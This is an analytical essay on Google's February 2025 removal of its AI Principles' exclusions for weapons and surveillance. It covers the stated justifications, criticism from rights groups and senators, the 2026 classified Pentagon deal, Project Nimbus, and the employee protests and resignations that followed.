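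Google argued that common standards would help governments avoid conflicting rules, which would be especially hard for start-ups to follow. Common headings also let readers compare companies, and auditors can check a company more easily against a published standard than against its own principles. The early case studies were also weak in this respect, because Google chose them and nobody outside the company could tell how typical they were.

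The argument is less convincing as a defence of the reports themselves. Google organised only one of them around the NIST framework and dropped its headings a year later, so readers cannot compare the last two reports section by section. The framework also does not prevent a company from publishing how many projects it reviewed, how many it stopped and a few examples. In 2023 Google withheld some details of its fairness tests for security reasons, which is reasonable because attackers could exploit them, but it is hard to see how attackers could exploit knowing that Google had declined to build a credit-scoring tool.

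## What did the 2025 revision of the principles remove, and how was it defended?

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of four kinds of applications it would not pursue. The new text keeps two of the exclusions in a weaker form, as general aims to weigh benefits against risks and to respect international law and human rights. It has no counterpart to the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis defended the new principles in that day's announcement post, mainly by arguing that democracies should lead in AI, but they did not mention that the list had been removed.

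### The old and new texts

Tiku and De Vynck reported in the Washington Post article *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still on Google's website the previous Thursday. The left column below summarises the exclusions in Google's 2023 report, and the right column gives the closest wording in the new text, Google's *AI Principles*.

| Excluded until February 2025 | Closest wording since then |
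|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons and other technologies that mainly serve to injure people | None |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None, apart from a general promise of "promoting privacy and security" |
| Technologies whose purpose breaks international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" international law and human rights |

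The exclusion for overall harm had always let Google weigh benefits against risks, provided it added "appropriate safety constraints". The new text keeps the test of benefits against risks but lists it under the heading "Bold innovation", as a description of what Google builds. This change probably makes little practical difference, because Google judged the benefits itself under both versions.

The loss of the weapons exclusion matters more. The old clause ruled out even lawful weapons, while the new text doesn't mention weapons or injury. International law permits armies to use many kinds of weapon, so Google could build a lawful one without breaching the new principles' general standards if it thought the benefits were large enough.

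The surveillance exclusion was narrower, since it had always allowed Google to sell surveillance tools that respected international norms. In 2022 Google was piloting a guide for judging such projects. Privacy is a recognised human right, so the new aim of respecting human rights arguably still covers the worst cases. But the principles no longer mention surveillance explicitly, so reviewers and employees have no specific sentence to cite.

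Google had previously said it would not pursue technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. In the 2025 revision, it instead promised oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align its work with those standards. The same sentence lists "user goals", but Google doesn't explain what happens when a user's goals conflict with human rights. Manyika and Hassabis were a little firmer in their post, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" these standards.

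Google also shortened the seven objectives. It kept human oversight, feedback, safety testing and the avoidance of unfair bias, but dropped its promises to offer explanations, a chance to appeal, and notice and consent for the use of data. It added a promise to respect intellectual property.

The revision is less of a break than it first appears, because Google had never promised to keep the exclusions for good. Below the old list, it had written that "this list may evolve" as its experience deepened. Readers could therefore expect changes to the list, but hardly its removal. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that experience had deepened Google's understanding of AI, but they didn't connect this to any of the four exclusions.

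Google had also long considered whether it was providing general-purpose tools or custom work when it assessed how a technology was likely to be used. It dropped this factor from the principles in 2025, but Manyika and Hassabis wrote in the post that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. They did not say which would face more scrutiny. Presumably custom work would, because it involves Google more closely in what the customer does. The distinction matters for defence because a company can sell an army the same model it sells to everyone else. Under the old principles, Google also considered how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use. Neither the new principles nor the post includes this factor.

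### The argument of the announcement post

Manyika and Hassabis wrote that since 2018 AI had gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks for developing it safely. They said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should cooperate on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". Google was updating its principles "with that backdrop", they wrote. They added that it would still assess specific projects and that its terms of service still prohibited illegal uses.

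The spread of AI justifies updating a text from 2018, and it does mean that one company's refusal to make weapons has less effect if armies can buy similar technology elsewhere. But it is a weak reason to drop the exclusions. The old clause covered technologies meant mainly to injure people, so Google could still have sold general-purpose models to almost anyone, including armed forces, for most purposes. It needed to drop the clause only if it wanted to build something more specialised, or to let a customer use a general-purpose model for tasks such as targeting without a dispute over the principles.

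The argument from shared standards is weaker still. Google's 2023 report already cited frameworks from the G7, NIST and the International Organization for Standardization and also printed the four exclusions, so the company evidently saw no conflict between them then. The NIST framework doesn't cover whether a company should build weapons, so it can't replace a clause that did.

Only the national security argument directly concerns weapons. If democracies need strong AI to defend themselves, a leading company that refuses to help may weaken them. An elected government also arguably has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, thought the revision made sense. He told Tiku and De Vynck that AI was increasingly important to the US military and that the policy now reflected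 "the new reality". Google's rival OpenAI had already agreed to develop technology for the Pentagon with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, and another rival, Anthropic, had joined the defence contractor Palantir to supply US intelligence and defence agencies.

Even so, national security doesn't justify everything that Google removed. Much security work, such as defending networks against hackers, involves no weapons, and the old principles allowed it. Wanting democracies to lead, guided by "respect for human rights", is also no reason to stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms. The new principles don't mention democracies or national security, and they don't limit defence work to democratic customers.

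### How Google described the change

The geopolitical argument appears only in the post. In the foreword to the February 2025 report, which Google published with the post, Laurie Richardson wrote that the updated principles "reflect what we're learning as AI continues to advance rapidly". The foreword to the February 2026 report attributes the update to Google's latest understanding of the opportunities and risks of "this platform shift". Both forewords present the revision as a response to technical progress, and neither mentions national security.

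None of the three texts mentions weapons or surveillance, or states that Google had removed anything. Richardson and King did not mention the revision in their 2026 post.

Hassabis went further in an interview after the revision, saying that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes the remark in his essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and argues that it contradicts the post. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against risks, which is true, but the remark is wrong about the text as a whole.

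It was also awkward given his own commitments. In 2015 he had said that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google ruled out using its technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2018 he and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, joined a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The sale terms and the pledge were separate from the AI Principles, so the revision did not cancel either.

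### Objections in 2025

Human rights groups objected within days. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) points out that Google did not explain how its products would "align with" human rights. It also notes that employees could at least cite the old principles when they objected to a project. It concludes that voluntary rules cannot replace law, since a company can abandon them at any time.

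Human Rights Watch overstated two points. Google had stopped promising not to develop weapons, but it had not announced that it would develop them. The organisation also wrote that the old text excluded all technology whose main purpose was surveillance, when it excluded only surveillance that broke international norms. Its argument about voluntary rules doesn't depend on either point, and the way Google made the change supports that argument. Anna Bacciarelli, the organisation's senior AI researcher, called the decision "unilateral" in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*.

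Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) calls the change a dangerous precedent. Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance or software that generates targets, according to Computer Weekly. He asked Google to reverse the revision and governments to pass binding rules.

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021, told Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, that the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". She also thought the removal erased years of work by ethics staff and activists. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, told Tiku and De Vynck that Google had also promised in the original principles to respect international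 law, while the US government routinely broke it. She saw the revision as a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises". If Irani is right, Google gave up less in February 2025 than Mitchell feared, because the original principles had never restrained it much.

Google gave these critics no specific reply. When reporters from Bloomberg and the Washington Post asked about the change, Google referred them to the announcement post and declined to answer the Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

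US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch then sought a fuller answer in a letter to Sundar Pichai published by Markey's office (2025). They complained that the post "made no reference" to the removal. They asked why Google had dropped the limits, whether it was developing or had deployed anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before starting projects that conflicted with the 2018 text. They requested written answers by 7 March 2025, but no public reply from Google is known.

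### Defence and surveillance work

In April 2026 Google amended its contract with the US Department of Defense to let the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work. A spokesperson confirmed the amendment in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) and said it included access through an API, which lets customers connect their own software to a model.

The full terms are classified, and public accounts of them rest on unnamed sources. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) repeats a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds, from the same report, that the parties agreed the Pentagon shouldn't use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons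 "without appropriate human oversight and control", but that Google has no veto over what the government does. According to Reuters, classified networks carry work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used Google's models to choose targets.

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Google defended its deal in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" that supplied AI for national security and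 that it supported agencies on both classified and unclassified projects.

The best-documented dispute over surveillance predates the revision and concerns Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide Israel's government with data centres and cloud services. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract forbids both companies from denying service to particular government bodies. According to training materials leaked in 2022, the tools included face detection and object tracking and were available to Israel's defence ministry. Breese also cites reporting that the ministry has used such tools to identify and watch Palestinians. Google says the work is not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence.

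A second dispute concerns the US Department of Homeland Security. Turner objected to Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the department after its officers killed at least two people in January 2026. His essay doesn't establish that the department used Google's AI for surveillance.

### Would the old principles have stopped the Pentagon deal?

Google could have argued that the deal complied with the old weapons clause because Gemini is a general-purpose model whose main purpose is not to injure anyone. But the clause also covered technologies whose principal "implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. If the Pentagon built a targeting system around Gemini, critics could have argued that the clause applied. Google would also have had trouble keeping a promise not to deploy AI in weapons if it had no veto over how the customer used the model. The old principles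 would probably have made the reported terms harder to defend, but would not clearly have forbidden them.

The Nimbus contract is a reason to doubt that the list would have stopped Google. Google signed it while all four exclusions were in force, and in doing so gave up some of its power to enforce them. The Washington Post had also found that Google gave Israel's military more access to its AI tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023, while the exclusions still applied. Google may have judged that none of this broke the exclusions, but it has not published any such assessment.

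The contracts don't establish why Google revised the principles. A wish for defence business is a plausible motive, since its rivals were already making such deals and Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion that year, largely on AI. Politics may have contributed too, because technology companies were seeking good relations with the new Trump administration. Manyika and Hassabis may also have believed their argument about democracies. In 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That came too late to explain the revision, but it could help explain why Google accepted the Pentagon's terms a few months later.

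### Staff protests in 2026

Employees tried to stop the Pentagon deal with an open letter to Pichai. More than 560 had signed when they published it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and the count later passed 600. News of the deal came out within hours of the letter. Google had given up the Project Maven contract after thousands signed a letter against it in 2018, but this time its leaders "dug in", as Fortune (2026) put it.

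Turner instead wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but Turner says the senior ones never replied. He also urged Dean to threaten to leave. Dean had publicly opposed using AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner assumes Dean never made the threat but offers no direct evidence.

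With the weapons exclusion gone, Turner based much of his case on DeepMind's sale terms and the 2018 pledge by Hassabis, Dean and others. Human Rights Watch had expected staff to lose a text they could cite, and his essay supports that expectation. Turner, who left Google on 9 June, claims that the deal includes no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. The reported wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons looks like a concession, but his description may be fair if Google can't enforce it.

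Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director also resigned over the military contracts that month. By August, DeepMind was strained by the dispute, delayed models and the loss of senior researchers. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) notes that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job after a "groundswell of pushback" from staff, but it doesn't establish that the protests caused his move.

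Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI. Sofia Liguori, who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, objected to both the Pentagon deal and Nimbus. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday.

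Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes checking them against its acceptable use policy and AI Principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the broadcast report. Google also said that staff can raise concerns safely and that it forbids retaliation. Its reply did not address Kirsch's point about control. Since February 2025, checking a contract against the AI Principles has not included asking whether the technology is a weapon.

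Liguori had spoken out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. Breese reports that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This is the clearest concession the protesters are known to have won, but it did not change the contracts.
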